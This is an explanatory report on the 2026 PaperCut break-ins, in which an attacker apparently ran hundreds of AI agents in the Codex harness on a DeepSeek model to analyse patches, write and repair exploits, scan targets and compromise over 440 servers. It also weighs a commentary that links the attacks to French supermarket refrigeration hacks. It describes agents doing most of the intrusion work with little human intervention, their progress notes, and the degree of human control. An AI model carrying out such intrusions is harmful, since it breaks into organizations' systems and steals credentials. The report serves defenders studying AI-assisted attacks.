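# The AI-assisted PaperCut attacks of 2026 and the hacking of French supermarket refrigeration

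## What happened, and what did the November analysis say?

The PaperCut attacks of 2026 were break-ins at schools, companies and public bodies that use PaperCut, a program for managing office printing. On 31 August an attacker, probably Russian-speaking, set AI agents (language models that pursue a task over many steps with software tools) to work on two flaws in the program. By the afternoon of 2 September the attacker had broken into at least 440 installed copies of PaperCut at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. GreyNoise, a security company that watches attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, made the attacks public on 9 September.

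In the second event, on the night of 11 to 12 October, attackers tampered with the small computers that run fridges and freezers in French supermarkets, and the food inside warmed up. The chief executive of one chain, Coopérative U, called the attack "unprecedented", according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* reported that 700 stores were affected.

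GreyNoise found that the attacker needed under four hours to breach the first victim. The attacker opened an empty workspace at 14:44 UTC on 31 August, four days after the software maker's warning, and was running commands on a real victim's server at 18:39. The mass campaign did not start until 08:30 the next morning, and GreyNoise's last recorded break-in came about 49 hours after the workspace opened. News accounts of the PaperCut attacks, such as Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, repeat the four-hour figure, which readers could mistake for the time taken to breach all 395.

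### The argument in Eurasia Review

*AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window*, published on 19 November 2026 in Eurasia Review, an online journal of world affairs, discusses the two cases together. It starts from the fact that a company publishing a software update cannot tell its customers that something was wrong without telling everybody else. Defenders then have to find the affected machines, judge whether it is safe to change them, and install the update. Attackers can compare the program before and after the update to work out where the weakness lay. The writer argues that AI reduces the attackers' labor, while many institutions still plan their defense around meetings and maintenance windows.

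The writer then turns to how governments and company boards measure security. A quarterly report can show that many critical updates were eventually installed, but it leaves out how long an essential service stayed open to attack in the meantime. For example, two hospitals might both install an urgent update three weeks after the warning and report identical quarterly figures. But if one cut off outside access to the vulnerable server on the first day and the other left it open throughout, only the first had any protection during those weeks. The writer would therefore measure the time from a usable warning to a confirmed safeguard, and the time an organization takes to detect and contain a break-in. Most of the article's practical advice follows from this, beginning with narrower remote access.

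The article is commentary, and its writer examined no servers and interviewed no victims. The PaperCut facts come from GreyNoise, and the refrigeration facts from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and from CERT-FR, France's national incident-response agency. Two further examples come from AI developers. Anthropic described a largely AI-operated espionage campaign in 2025. Google's threat researchers reported on 16 November 2026 that they had found a system of several AI agents on an exposed server. Someone had configured the system to compare programs before and after updates, prepare attacks and carry out steps without a person approving each one. The writer cannot confirm any of these findings, so the article would repeat any error in GreyNoise's count.

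Eurasia Review handles the facts it takes from other sources with some care. It says the PaperCut case does not prove that attackers exploit every new flaw within four hours, and notes that a firewall stopped the attacker at least once. It adds that Google did not show that every attack its researchers found being prepared had worked.

The word "shrinking" is harder to defend on this evidence, because it describes a trend and the article offers only a handful of recent cases, with no earlier figures for comparison. Showing that defenders now have less time would require dates for many flaws over several years. Help Net Security's *PaperCut NG/MF vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks* (2026) reports that affiliates of two ransomware gangs, Clop and LockBit, attacked the same software through two known flaws in 2023. PaperCut's chief executive, Chris Dance, writes in PaperCut's *Behind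 the scenes* (2026) that much of the wider damage that year came after details of the flaw became public, when more groups moved in. A rush of attackers after disclosure is therefore not new. AI agents may make the rush start sooner or reach further, but that claim needs its own evidence.

### Where the refrigeration case fits badly

The article contradicts itself about the supermarkets. The first of its opening key points says that AI-assisted attacks are collapsing the time between a warning and an intrusion, and the second begins "The same pattern appears" and names the French refrigeration attacks. Someone who reads only the key points will believe that AI caused the food to spoil, but much later the article states that "there is no public evidence that AI agents conducted these intrusions".

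"Same" most naturally refers to the point just before it, which is about AI and speed. Read more charitably, it could refer to the end of the second key point, which describes how shared software and remote connections create risks across borders. The refrigeration attacks do illustrate that. According to Unit 42's count, as reported by Eurasia Review, a further wave in early November hit more than 100 sites in at least ten other European countries. The key points are also imprecise about PaperCut. They say the campaign moved "from testing to real victims in under four hours", but the body of the article refers to a single first victim.

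Even apart from AI, the article's argument about speed does not apply to the fridges. The writer concedes that nobody has confirmed how the attackers got in, so there is no known warning from which to measure how quickly they acted. The Business Times reported that Danfoss, one of the makers of the affected controllers, said most of the compromised devices were obsolete models that no longer received updates. Attackers don't need to act before an update reaches such devices, because no update is coming. The supermarket case does support the article's separate point that an operator can shut off outside access to a device without waiting for anyone to repair it.

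Fridge controllers are what engineers call operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment, much as a home thermostat switches a boiler on and off. Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe’s Supermarkets* explains that a supermarket's equipment includes temperature sensors, compressors, defrosting mechanisms and alarms, and that technicians can adjust it without visiting the store. Owners of such equipment have good reason to be slow with updates, since a faulty one can halt a physical process. Eurasia Review treats this as a serious objection to moving faster, but argues that operators should agree beforehand on restrictions they can impose safely at short notice, and leave riskier changes to people who are accountable for them.

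### PaperCut and its users

PaperCut's founders, Chris Dance and Matt Doran, were students in the late 1990s at a university with 27,000 students and thousands of printers. Dance also worked part-time in the computer department of a high school, and he says on the company's website that he saw bins there overflowing with abandoned printouts. Their program let the school monitor its printing and reduce waste. Organizations now use PaperCut to track printing, copying and scanning and to charge people for it. A student who pays for photocopies in a college library may well be using it without knowing.

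Two versions of PaperCut matter here. PaperCut NG manages printing from an organization's computers and servers. PaperCut MF does that too, and also runs on the touchscreens of large office machines that print, copy and scan. PaperCut's *Easy printing* claims 112 million users in 70,000 organizations, and a later product listing, G2's *PaperCut Reviews*, gives more than 200 million in over 100,000. These are marketing figures, and they presumably include users of the company's cloud products, Hive and Pocket, which did not have the two flaws. They still show that PaperCut is ordinary, widely used software.

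Both versions depend on a central program, the Application Server, and an organization normally has just one. GreyNoise notes that on Windows it runs by default with the highest level of rights on its machine, which is usually connected to the directory of the organization's user accounts. An intruder who takes over the Application Server therefore starts from a strong position. PaperCut advises customers not to expose this server directly to the internet unless they need to and have protected it, but some had exposed it anyway.

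### The terms, as they apply to PaperCut

An *exploit* is code, or a procedure, that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. If a vending machine drops a free drink whenever someone presses two buttons at once, the fault in the machine is the flaw and pressing the buttons is the exploit. PaperCut's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026) describes the two flaws that the PaperCut exploit combined. The first let a stranger change some settings without logging in, because the server could act on certain requests before it had finished checking who sent them. The second let someone who could change the settings make the server run program code. Each flaw was serious alone, but a stranger with no password needed both to take control.

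A *patch* is a software update that removes a flaw, and it protects a system only once someone installs it. PaperCut released its first emergency patch at 02:10 on 28 August Australian time, when it was still 27 August in Europe and America. It issued two more emergency patches by 1 September, and fully tested releases on 10 September. PaperCut did not patch version 23 or older, so customers using those versions had to upgrade to a newer one.

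A *zero-day* is a flaw that someone attacks before the software's maker has released a patch. An *n-day* is a flaw that the maker has already disclosed or patched, but that remains open on systems without the patch.

The PaperCut flaws were zero-days first and n-days later. At 9:42 on the morning of 27 August, Australian time, a customer in education reported that someone seemed to have broken into its server. Dance's team first suspected an n-day, thinking the customer might have missed an old patch. But the server's logs pointed to a route that nobody at the company recognized, and by midday PaperCut was treating the case as a zero-day. The flaws became n-days once the emergency patches were out, and the attacker of 31 August used them after that.

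*Time to exploit* is the interval between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack. It is negative if the attack came first, as it did with PaperCut, where somebody was breaking in before the company knew the flaws existed. The attacker with the AI agents arrived later and found servers that their owners had not yet patched or shielded, so the negative figure does not show how fast that attacker was.

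The exploit gave the attacker *remote code execution*, the ability to run commands on someone else's computer over a network. Depending on the rights of the program under attack, the attacker can install software, read or delete data, or create new accounts, according to *Multiple Vulnerabilities in PaperCut Products Could Allow for Remote Code Execution* (2026), a warning from MS-ISAC, an American center that shares information about cyber threats.

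Remote code execution on the print server gives an attacker control of that one computer. A *domain administrator* account controls all the Windows computers and user accounts an organization manages together. GreyNoise saw the attacker obtain one at only 12 of the organizations.

An ordinary chatbot asked about a trip writes an itinerary, whereas an *AI agent* with the right tools can look up the trains, try to book one, detect that the payment failed and try again. The attacker's agents worked this way on a longer and more harmful task. Blackpoint Cyber, a security company that traced the same campaign to a server the attacker had left open, found progress notes there in the voice of an assistant reporting to a user on its work. One note recorded that a long scan had been "interrupted by user", according to the company's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*.

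An agent has two parts, which can come from different companies. The *model* is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The *harness* is the software around it that supplies tools, files and instructions. In the PaperCut campaign, the harness was OpenAI's Codex, but GreyNoise states that the attacker ran the agents on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, not on one of OpenAI's. A headline saying that OpenAI's Codex broke into hundreds of organizations would therefore be misleading.

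## How did the attacker reach a real victim in under four hours?

The attacker's work was easier because it started late. By the afternoon of 31 August, other intruders had already found and used the two PaperCut flaws, PaperCut had released patches that anyone could compare with the unpatched program, and security companies had publicly explained how the attack worked. Neither GreyNoise nor Blackpoint Cyber, the two companies that traced the campaign, estimates how long the attacker would have needed without the agents.

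### The attacks that came first

The earliest publicly dated attack appears in Huntress' *PaperCut Actively Exploited* (2026). Huntress, a company that monitors its customers' computers for break-ins, found one intrusion on 26 August that lasted under two minutes and another on 27 August. Both times, the intruder did little more than look around the server.

PaperCut received the education customer's report at 9:42 am on 27 August, eastern Australian time. That was 23:42 on 26 August in UTC, which GreyNoise uses. Huntress gives no hour for its first case, so it could have come before or after that report. Neither company names the victims, and some of these incidents may be the same.

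The education customer's monitoring systems detected the intruder quickly, and its staff isolated the affected machine almost at once. That preserved the server's logs, whereas the intruder in Huntress' first case had deleted PaperCut's main log. At 17:05 a second organization in the same region reported similar activity and had captured more detail. PaperCut's chief executive, Chris Dance, writes that these records let his engineers reconstruct much more of the attack. In an update to its advisory, quoted by Help Net Security, PaperCut credited a university customer's security and forensics teams with the information it needed to reproduce a flaw.

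PaperCut published the advisory on 27 August, while the attacks were still going on. The company told customers whose servers were open to the internet to restrict access immediately, and explained very little else. Dance, who had the 2023 attacks in mind, says this was deliberate because even a minor technical clue might have helped somebody recreate the exploit while customers were still exposed.

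A summary of the two flaws followed on 28 August. PaperCut rated the first, which needed no login, 8.8 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale, and the second, which led to code execution, 9.4. It treated every version of PaperCut NG and MF as affected. Dance admits that he had contributed to the code behind the first flaw. That code had been through several security audits and simulated attacks, none of which had found this combination.

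Meanwhile, the early intruders in some cases went further and installed ordinary remote-access software, the kind a help desk uses to take over an employee's screen, on the servers they took. They then added a second such program as a backup. Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026) reported this on 31 August and added that the intruders' ultimate goal was unknown. PaperCut said it knew nothing about who they were. No published account connects them to the attacker with the AI agents.

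### Three emergency patches in five days

PaperCut released its first emergency patch 16 hours and 28 minutes after the education customer's report. It saved time partly by skipping its usual slow testing, in which staff try new versions by hand on real printers. The patch covered only versions 25 and 26.

watchTowr, a security company that looks for weaknesses before attackers do, found a way around PaperCut's first patch on 28 August. PaperCut released a second patch at 10:42 UTC that day, about eighteen and a half hours after the first, and extended it to version 24 about 86 minutes later. SC Media's *PaperCut issues emergency patches for actively exploited critical vulnerability* (2026) reports that PaperCut had worked with watchTowr and Huntress on ways around the first patch.

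The third patch came out at 08:22 UTC on 1 September. It fixed two problems caused by the earlier patches, including one with logging in at some organizations, and closed further attack routes that PaperCut had seen intruders using. The full releases of 10 September contained all of these fixes.

A conscientious administrator therefore had to patch the same server up to three times between a Friday and the following Tuesday, and again the week after for the full release. The emergency patches kept the version number of the release they were based on, so PaperCut's built-in warning stayed on the screen even after a server had been patched. Official advice also called for both speed and caution. On 2 September, NCSC Ireland's *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in PaperCut MF/NG* (2026), an advisory from the Irish government's cybersecurity center, recommended installing the updates "with the highest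 priority, after thorough testing".

Many customers had no patch for the version they were running. Of roughly 2,500 PaperCut installations that Huntress tracks, 47% were on version 23 or older.

### What was public by 31 August

According to GreyNoise, the attacker first downloaded PaperCut's advisory and copies of the program from before and after the patch, then searched the internet for exploits that others had published. GreyNoise does not report what the search found, although there was a good deal to find.

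Huntress had rebuilt the whole attack on a test server and published a general explanation of the first flaw. On 28 August another security company, Rapid7, published a more detailed analysis, *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026), and updated it the same day to say that the first patch could be bypassed. An attacker starting on 31 August could therefore read in a few minutes what PaperCut's engineers had worked through the night to find out.

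Ready-made attack code was also available by 31 August, when Rapid7 noted that Metasploit, a free collection of exploits for testing defenses, now included one for the PaperCut flaws. *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026* (2026), a daily security briefing from the SANS Internet Storm Center, included an item titled "PaperCut Public Exploit Available". The security company Horizon3 also had a commercial test ready on 31 August, according to its timeline in *PaperCut NG/MF Authentication Bypass and Unsafe Dynamic Class Loading Vulnerabilities*.

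These sources don't give the hour when the Metasploit code was released, so it may not have been available yet when the attacker opened the workspace at 14:44 UTC. The attacker's files suggest it mattered more later. Blackpoint Cyber found that the attacker first developed a separate exploit, then brought in the Metasploit version because the original was unreliable against some servers. The written analyses, already three days old when the workspace was opened, are more likely to have helped at the start, though neither company that traced the campaign says the agents read them.

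Other attackers had certainly learned enough. watchTowr runs real PaperCut servers as decoys so that it can observe attacks on them, and watchTowr's *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day* describes what happened there. The first attempts came at about 18:00 UTC on 30 August, and most of them only checked whether the first flaw was present. In the early hours of 31 August one attacker went further. A first attempt at 02:51 failed because of a bug, and at 03:44 the attacker returned with a corrected version that worked. Eighteen seconds later somebody began looking through the decoy's files, pausing between actions in a way that suggested a person reading the results. (watchTowr has shifted these times slightly to protect its decoys.)

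That was eleven hours before the attacker with the AI agents created a workspace. watchTowr concluded from the growing number of attempts that working knowledge of the flaws was "very much in the public domain".

On the same day, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added both flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. CISA released the updated list at 14:55 UTC, according to the security bulletin *PaperCut NG/MF unauth admin config plus class-loading* (2026). The attacker had started ten minutes earlier, so the update probably did not prompt the campaign.

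### From an empty workspace to a server in Australia

GreyNoise's phrase "empty workspace" describes a new project folder. The attacker had done this before. GreyNoise had seen attacks on other companies' products from the same internet address since early July, and the attacker reused a list from previous campaigns of countries to avoid. The under-four-hours figure doesn't include any time spent acquiring the computers, setting up the AI or gaining experience.

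The workspace dates from 14:44:55 UTC on 31 August. By 15:18 the attacker had a first list of servers that might be vulnerable, but no working exploit. At 15:54, according to GreyNoise, the attacker was comparing the vulnerable and patched versions, developing exploits, and testing them against patched and unpatched servers in Africa.

The headline figure of under four hours is open to question because GreyNoise does not say who owned the servers in the African tests. If they belonged to strangers, the attacker was already trying the exploits on real organizations about 70 minutes after starting. But GreyNoise does not classify the tests as unauthorized access, and it puts the first break-in almost three hours later. This is supported by notes that Blackpoint Cyber recovered. According to the notes, nobody had yet tried to run code on a public system at the stage of testing in a private lab,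 so the African tests probably did not go that far.

At 16:09 the attacker had a tool that could check many servers at once, and within seconds it had found 462 that looked vulnerable. After two rounds of improvements to the tool, the list had grown to 1,005 addresses by 16:26. SecurityWeek's *PaperCut Exploitation Escalates to Active Intrusions* cites a similar independent estimate of all PaperCut servers open to the internet, more than 1,000, from Shadowserver, a nonprofit that scans for exposed systems. The two counts may not cover the same servers, but the attacker seems to have found most of the available targets in well under two hours.

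At 16:35 the attacker built the private test lab, a small imitation of an organization's network with a vulnerable PaperCut server and a second server to manage user accounts. By 17:02 the lab also had eight invented users. The attacker would not have needed them just to break into PaperCut, which suggests the attacker was rehearsing the next step, searching for passwords and more powerful accounts.

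The two companies' accounts differ slightly on the order of events. Blackpoint says local testing came before the tool for checking many servers, whereas GreyNoise dates the lab to about 25 minutes after the tool. The attacker may have started with a single test copy of PaperCut and built the imitation network around it later. Both accounts agree that the attacker went from research to a working tool within hours on 31 August, but Blackpoint doesn't give a separate time for the first victim, so the under-four-hours figure depends on GreyNoise.

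GreyNoise's timeline then has no entry for 97 minutes, about two-fifths of the whole interval. At 18:39:39 the attacker was running commands on a server in Australia.

Getting full control of that organization took longer. GreyNoise puts the confirmation of a domain administrator account there at 21:00, about two hours and twenty minutes after the break-in. Meanwhile, the attacker removed 28 countries from the target list at 19:14, and by about 20:50 each target had its own package of attack files. The agents did most of this work themselves. GreyNoise's researchers told SC Media that they saw only "a handful of perceived human interruptions" (*PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, 2026).

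### The mass attack

The attacker launched the mass attack at 08:30 on 1 September, nearly fourteen hours after breaking into the first victim, in Australia. GreyNoise's timeline has no entries from 21:00 the night before until 07:00 that morning, when the attacker refined the target list again using a commercial service that catalogs internet-connected computers. Blackpoint Cyber found a record from the same day of the attacker feeding 517 targets into the program that ran the attacks.

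The agents broke into 11 organizations in the first 26 seconds and began harvesting credentials within a minute. After an hour they had broken into 78 organizations, and the attacker had a domain administrator account at eight of them.

The program broke into eleven organizations in 26 seconds, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. Each break-in may have taken longer than that, because the program attacked many servers at the same time. This speed doesn't require a language model at the moment of attack. watchTowr saw a different intruder take over one of its decoys in under five seconds, and did not report any sign of AI agents. Once somebody has written and tested an exploit, an ordinary program can quickly run it against a long list of servers. The attacker's agents may have shortened the time needed to write and test the exploit.

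The pace fell sharply after the first hour. The last break-in of 1 September came at 23:12:04, by which time the total was more than 223 PaperCut systems. If the 78 organizations of the first hour had about one system each, the rate dropped to around 11 systems an hour for the rest of the day. A slowdown would be expected if the easiest targets were breached first and the rest needed repeated attempts. At 17:01, for example, the attacker failed to get past a firewall operated by the internet company Cloudflare. Around then, the attacker also noticed performance problems and adjusted the settings for American targets.

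The attacker broke into the remaining systems over the following day, and GreyNoise recorded the last break-in at 15:45:35 on 2 September. Files that Blackpoint recovered show the attacker still sorting through unfinished targets on 3 September, deciding which were worth another try.

### Had the victims installed a patch?

The published evidence does not establish that every victim had ignored PaperCut's warnings for four days. GreyNoise does not say which of the compromised instances had an emergency patch, or which patch they had.

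Servers with only the first patch were probably still vulnerable to this campaign. Rapid7 had reported a way around that patch on 28 August, and the attacker later used public Metasploit code that, according to *PaperCut NG/MF unauth admin config plus class-loading*, could get past the first patch but not the second.

The second patch is harder to judge. Authorities and security companies treated it as the fix for several days. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *PaperCut security advisory (AV26-858)* (2026) listed only versions before the second patch as affected, and *PaperCut NG/MF Authentication Bypass and Unsafe Dynamic Class Loading Vulnerabilities* advised readers to install it. But Help Net Security reported on 31 August that watchTowr had found several ways around the patches and one more way past the login check. When the third patch appeared the next day, Rapid7 warned that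 anyone who had installed only the first or second was "not fully protected".

This is more worrying because PaperCut says intruders were already using the routes that the third patch closed. But those intruders could have been attacking servers with no patch at all, and PaperCut does not say whether the attacker with the AI agents was among them.

The attacker's own records don't settle which patches the victims had installed either. The tests in Africa covered both patched and unpatched servers, but GreyNoise does not give the results. Blackpoint Cyber published a breakdown of 291 failed attempts from 1 September, but it sorts them by where they failed and doesn't list the patch each server had. A list of victims' version numbers wouldn't help, because the emergency patches kept the old numbers. Some victims had probably installed nothing, and others may have installed the first or second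 patch and believed they were safe, but there is no way to tell from the public record how many were in each group.

### Different clocks for the same attack

How long the attack took depends on when one starts counting. The intervals below are calculated from the times that GreyNoise and PaperCut published, with PaperCut's Australian times converted to UTC.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
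| First customer report, 26 August 23:42 | First emergency patch, 27 August 16:10 | 16 h 28 min |
| First emergency patch, 27 August 16:10 | First victim of the AI campaign, 31 August 18:39 | about 98 hours |
| Workspace created, 31 August 14:44 | First victim, 31 August 18:39 | 3 h 55 min |
| Workspace created, 31 August 14:44 | Mass launch, 1 September 08:30 | about 18 hours |
| Workspace created, 31 August 14:44 | More than 223 systems, 1 September 23:12 | about 32 hours |
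| Workspace created, 31 August 14:44 | Last recorded break-in, 2 September 15:45 | about 49 hours |

The interval of 3 hours and 55 minutes starts when the attacker decided to begin, which defenders could not see. It measures how fast the attacker worked. Organizations running version 25 or 26 had about 98 hours between the first patch and this campaign's first break-in anywhere, and longer before the mass launch. They could also block outside access from the day of the advisory. The organizations attacked on 26 August had no warning.

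The working speed still matters, because the next attacker may not wait four days. If this one had opened the workspace when the first patch came out and worked at the same pace, the first victim would have been compromised at about 20:05 UTC on 27 August, or 6:05 on Friday morning in eastern Australia. Many administrators would not yet have read that a patch existed. The attacker would probably have been slower, though, because Rapid7 had not yet published its analysis and the attacker would have had to work out more alone.

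Defenders' work gives a rough idea of how quickly an attack could be developed with less public information. PaperCut had released its second patch within about eighteen and a half hours of the first, so watchTowr had found a way around the first by then. Huntress had reproduced the full attack by 13:25 UTC on 28 August, about 21 hours after the first patch, when Help Net Security quoted its findings. Both teams may have finished well before those times. The difference between 21 hours and four does not show how much time AI saved, because Huntress also had logs from real break-ins and the sources do not say whether either team used AI.

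PaperCut released its third patch at 08:22 UTC on 1 September, and the mass launch began eight minutes later, at 08:30. Nothing in the published evidence connects the two, and the attacker had been refining the target list since 07:00. The first victims got no benefit from the patch, which came out at 4:22 a.m. in New York, too late to help them. Organizations that the attacker reached later had more time, as the break-ins continued for another 31 hours.

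## What did the AI agents do, and what did the human do?

A person almost certainly chose PaperCut as the target. That person also listed countries to avoid, interrupted the agents at times and left many compromised servers alone for days. AI agents seem to have done most of the work, studying the flaws, writing and repairing attack programs, and tracking hundreds of targets. GreyNoise and Blackpoint Cyber both support this outline, although they describe the campaign in quite different terms. Neither company has published a full record of what the attacker typed and what the agents did in response.

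### Codex without an OpenAI model

According to GreyNoise, the attacker used OpenAI's Codex harness to run hundreds of agents on a DeepSeek model and gave them publicly available security tools.

In a setup like this, the harness sends the model the attacker's instructions and the results of each action so far. The model writes the next step, and the harness carries it out. The attacker wasn't using OpenAI's models, so calling this "an OpenAI-powered attack" would wrongly suggest that those models' safeguards had failed.

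GreyNoise put the word "harness" in brackets after Codex, and "not OpenAI models" after DeepSeek. The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) left out both notes and described agents "powered by OpenAI Codex, a DeepSeek model" and various tools. A reader who has never heard of a harness could easily conclude that OpenAI and DeepSeek models had shared the work.

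Other attackers combine products in the same way. Unit 42 describes one who ran DeepSeek in a different harness, Hermes Agent, and directed it through the messaging app Telegram. The same attacker had also set up four other families of models and tried Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code on a small scale. Unit 42 thinks the attacker was probably comparing the available products.

GreyNoise is the only source that identifies the model as DeepSeek. Its summary of the campaign does not give the model's version or explain how the researchers recognized it. Blackpoint Cyber, which examined the attacker's files, says the files do not identify the model behind every change.

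The figure of "hundreds" of agents also comes only from GreyNoise, whose summary does not explain the count. The number may come from the hundreds of remote login sessions to a second attack server that GreyNoise's timeline records when the mass campaign began. Blackpoint gives no count of agents. It found a program that could attack up to 200 servers at once, but this was an ordinary program working through a list, not 200 agents each studying one school's network.

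### Notes from an assistant to its user

Blackpoint published its findings on 9 September, the same day as GreyNoise. Its researchers had found the attacker's open server by tracing an attack they had stopped. On 15 October the security company Hunt.io published *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit*, which describes three open directories on the same server that held status files, research notes and operating instructions for the agents.

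The assistant-style notes that Blackpoint recovered include one from 31 August about "building the material dump requested by user". A programmer would be unlikely to write that way in a private work diary.

The notes also helped the work continue across sessions, since a language model retains nothing from an earlier session unless the information is supplied again. They listed finished work, obstacles, ideas to try next and file locations. One file summarized the important points so that a new session could start where the last one had stopped. Blackpoint also found software for giving agents a lasting memory and coordinating their work, but treats it as background because its presence doesn't prove that the attacker used it in this campaign.

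An early scan shows how the notes worked. The user interrupted it partway through, possibly because it was long, though the notes don't give a reason. The notes recorded the interruption and listed changes to make the next attempt quicker, such as a simple first check to rule out servers that weren't running PaperCut, so the attacker did not have to explain the problem again later.

As the campaign grew, more of the notes were about problems. Many copies of the attack program ran at the same time and interfered with each other by trying to use the same connection point on the attacker's machine. A revised version prevented this. Another time, adding a new feature accidentally removed an earlier fix, which a later code review restored.

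One of the errors made the attack look more successful than it was. The program treated a certain phrase as proof that it had gained control of a server, but its own instructions contained the same phrase, so it could record a success before any connection had opened. Either the human or an AI agent noticed the error, and later versions required evidence of a real connection. Errors like this can mislead researchers who rely on the attacker's own records.

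GreyNoise reported a similar repair. In its timeline entry for 17:15 UTC on 1 September, it wrote that a bug was "found and fixed automatically" while the campaign went on collecting credentials. GreyNoise did not identify the bug, so it may or may not be one that Blackpoint described.

A capable human programmer could have made all of these repairs, and none of them proves by itself that an AI agent was involved. Blackpoint bases its case on the combination of notes addressed to a user, frequent changes to the code, and a repeated cycle of running the program, reviewing the result and trying again. It says only that AI assistance "appears to have" helped keep the project moving, and it does not attribute each repair to a person or a model.

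### What ordinary programs did

Much of the campaign's scale came from ordinary automation. The attack program could go through its target list up to 100 times, skipping the servers it had finished with. Other programs combined lists of possible targets, removed duplicates, filtered out certain countries and checked which servers were reachable. The broadest list Blackpoint recovered held 4,107 internet addresses, compared with the 517 targets the attacker fed into the attack program on 1 September.

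Blackpoint calls these programs "deterministic automation", meaning that they follow fixed rules. They can repeat a step many times, but they can't adapt if it keeps failing. Attackers had programs like this long before language models existed.

Blackpoint credits AI with the tasks that fixed rules handle badly: finding out why an attack failed, judging whether to try again, changing the code and remembering the plan for next time. A server might refuse a command because the attacker lacked permission, or because the command was meant for Windows and the server ran Linux. Repeating the command would fail in both cases, and each would need a different fix. The attacker's records grouped failures by cause, so the next version of the program could handle each cause separately.

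The division is less clear because agents seem to have helped write and revise the ordinary programs. Even an organization broken into by a simple program, with no language model making decisions at the time, could therefore have been a victim of an AI-assisted campaign.

The attacker delegated research, programming, testing, troubleshooting and record-keeping to AI agents. Blackpoint says the attack techniques were familiar and considers AI's strongest effect on the campaign to be that it reduced human effort. That is a reasonable reading of the files, but nobody has measured how much effort was saved.

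### Where a person was in control

Choosing PaperCut was the most important human decision, though the evidence that a human made it is indirect. The earlier attacks that GreyNoise traced to the same internet address involved products from five other companies, so the attacker was already in the habit of picking widely used software. No published file shows an agent reading new security warnings and choosing PaperCut by itself, but none contains the attacker's first instruction either.

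The country exclusions are better documented, since Blackpoint found both the list and later changes to it.

The attacker was also asked for approval at least once. At 16:04 UTC on 31 August, about ten minutes after GreyNoise's entry for the first tests of the exploits, the attacker "is prompted for permission to continue". GreyNoise doesn't say what the permission was for or how the attacker answered, but the next tool was ready five minutes later, so the answer was presumably yes. A harness may routinely ask for approval before certain actions, so the request doesn't show that the model objected.

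The interruptions show that a person could stop the agents and sometimes did, but not how closely that person was watching the rest of the time.

GreyNoise found that the attacker did not follow up on every compromised server immediately, which is some of the best evidence of human control. In some cases days passed between the first break-in and the takeover of a domain administrator account, and GreyNoise attributes the delay only to "a lack of action by the adversary". Agents ordered to take over every network as fast as possible would have had no reason to wait. The attacker may not have given such an order, or may have had too many victims to deal with at once.

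A gap in GreyNoise's timeline from midnight to 10 a.m. Moscow time may be another clue, since it would fit a person who slept before launching the mass attack. The evidence is weak because the timeline covers only 25 selected events, nobody has established where the attacker lives, and the "attacker" could be several people.

The attacker's motive is unknown. Nevan Beal, an analyst at Blackpoint, told The Hacker News that the methods resembled those of criminals who break into networks and sell the access to others, but that there was not enough evidence to conclude that this was the attacker's aim. The agents' notes recorded progress towards a goal but not its purpose.

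### How autonomous was the campaign?

GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* calls the campaign "AI-orchestrated" in its subtitle. The company's researchers told SC Media that "the overwhelming majority of the tasks were autonomous". Blackpoint writes that the campaign is "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation".

These two statements are compatible. GreyNoise is talking about the share of tasks, and a person can make very few decisions and still control a project. Suppose that an agent carries out a thousand steps and its user intervenes five times, to choose the target, set limits, approve a test, stop a scan and start the main attack. More than 99% of the steps would be autonomous, but the user would have made most of the decisions that mattered to the victims. (These numbers are invented, since neither company has published a count.)

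Blackpoint also says that nothing in the files shows a model discovering a zero-day, choosing hundreds of targets and compromising them with no human involved. GreyNoise never claimed nearly that much, and its timeline describes "AI agents directed by a malicious cyber actor". However, the heading above that description is "mass exploitation by an AI agent", which gives a different impression on its own.

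GreyNoise and Blackpoint agree that the attacker used AI from the first research to the management of the campaign, and that a person was involved throughout. How much that person did is unsettled. The "handful" of human interruptions that GreyNoise reported includes only those its researchers could detect. A person who read the agents' notes every hour and was satisfied with them might leave no trace. Blackpoint more cautiously says the files do not show that every decision was autonomous. GreyNoise may be right about the tasks, but the published evidence isn't enough to check.

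Press descriptions vary more widely than the research. Help Net Security wrote that the attacker "handed the job" to agents, which did most of the break-in on their own. This is close to GreyNoise's view. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* says only that the PaperCut attacker "likely used AI tools" to build and test exploits and assemble a target list. "Likely" is too weak, because the assistant-style notes and GreyNoise's identification of the harness leave little doubt that the attacker used AI, though it is uncertain how much the attacker supervised it.

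The TechRadar article is mainly about a system that Google's threat researchers reported in November and that continuously examined popular web applications. According to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, Google said it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". In the PaperCut campaign, by contrast, a person seems to have chosen the software and decided when to begin.

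*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) presents Google's case as an attack that took place. Google found stolen victim data on the server, but NDTV points out that Google did not explicitly link the theft to an exploit the system had made. People had also written the system's configuration, or at least left comments in it in Russian, so "without a human in the loop" describes how the system ran after someone had set it up.

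### The countries the attacker meant to avoid

The attacker's exclusion list contained 28 countries and territories. Only 11 were in the former Soviet region, including Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, though Help Net Security says most were. The others included China, Iran, Brazil, Turkey and South Africa. A Russian-speaking criminal might spare nearby countries to avoid trouble with the police at home, but that would not explain Brazil or Zimbabwe. Blackpoint found no explanation in the files.

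The exclusions did not fully work. Eight of the 28 excluded countries appear in GreyNoise's table of victims, with 20 of the 440 compromised instances. South Africa had nine, Brazil had five, and China, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Zimbabwe had one each.

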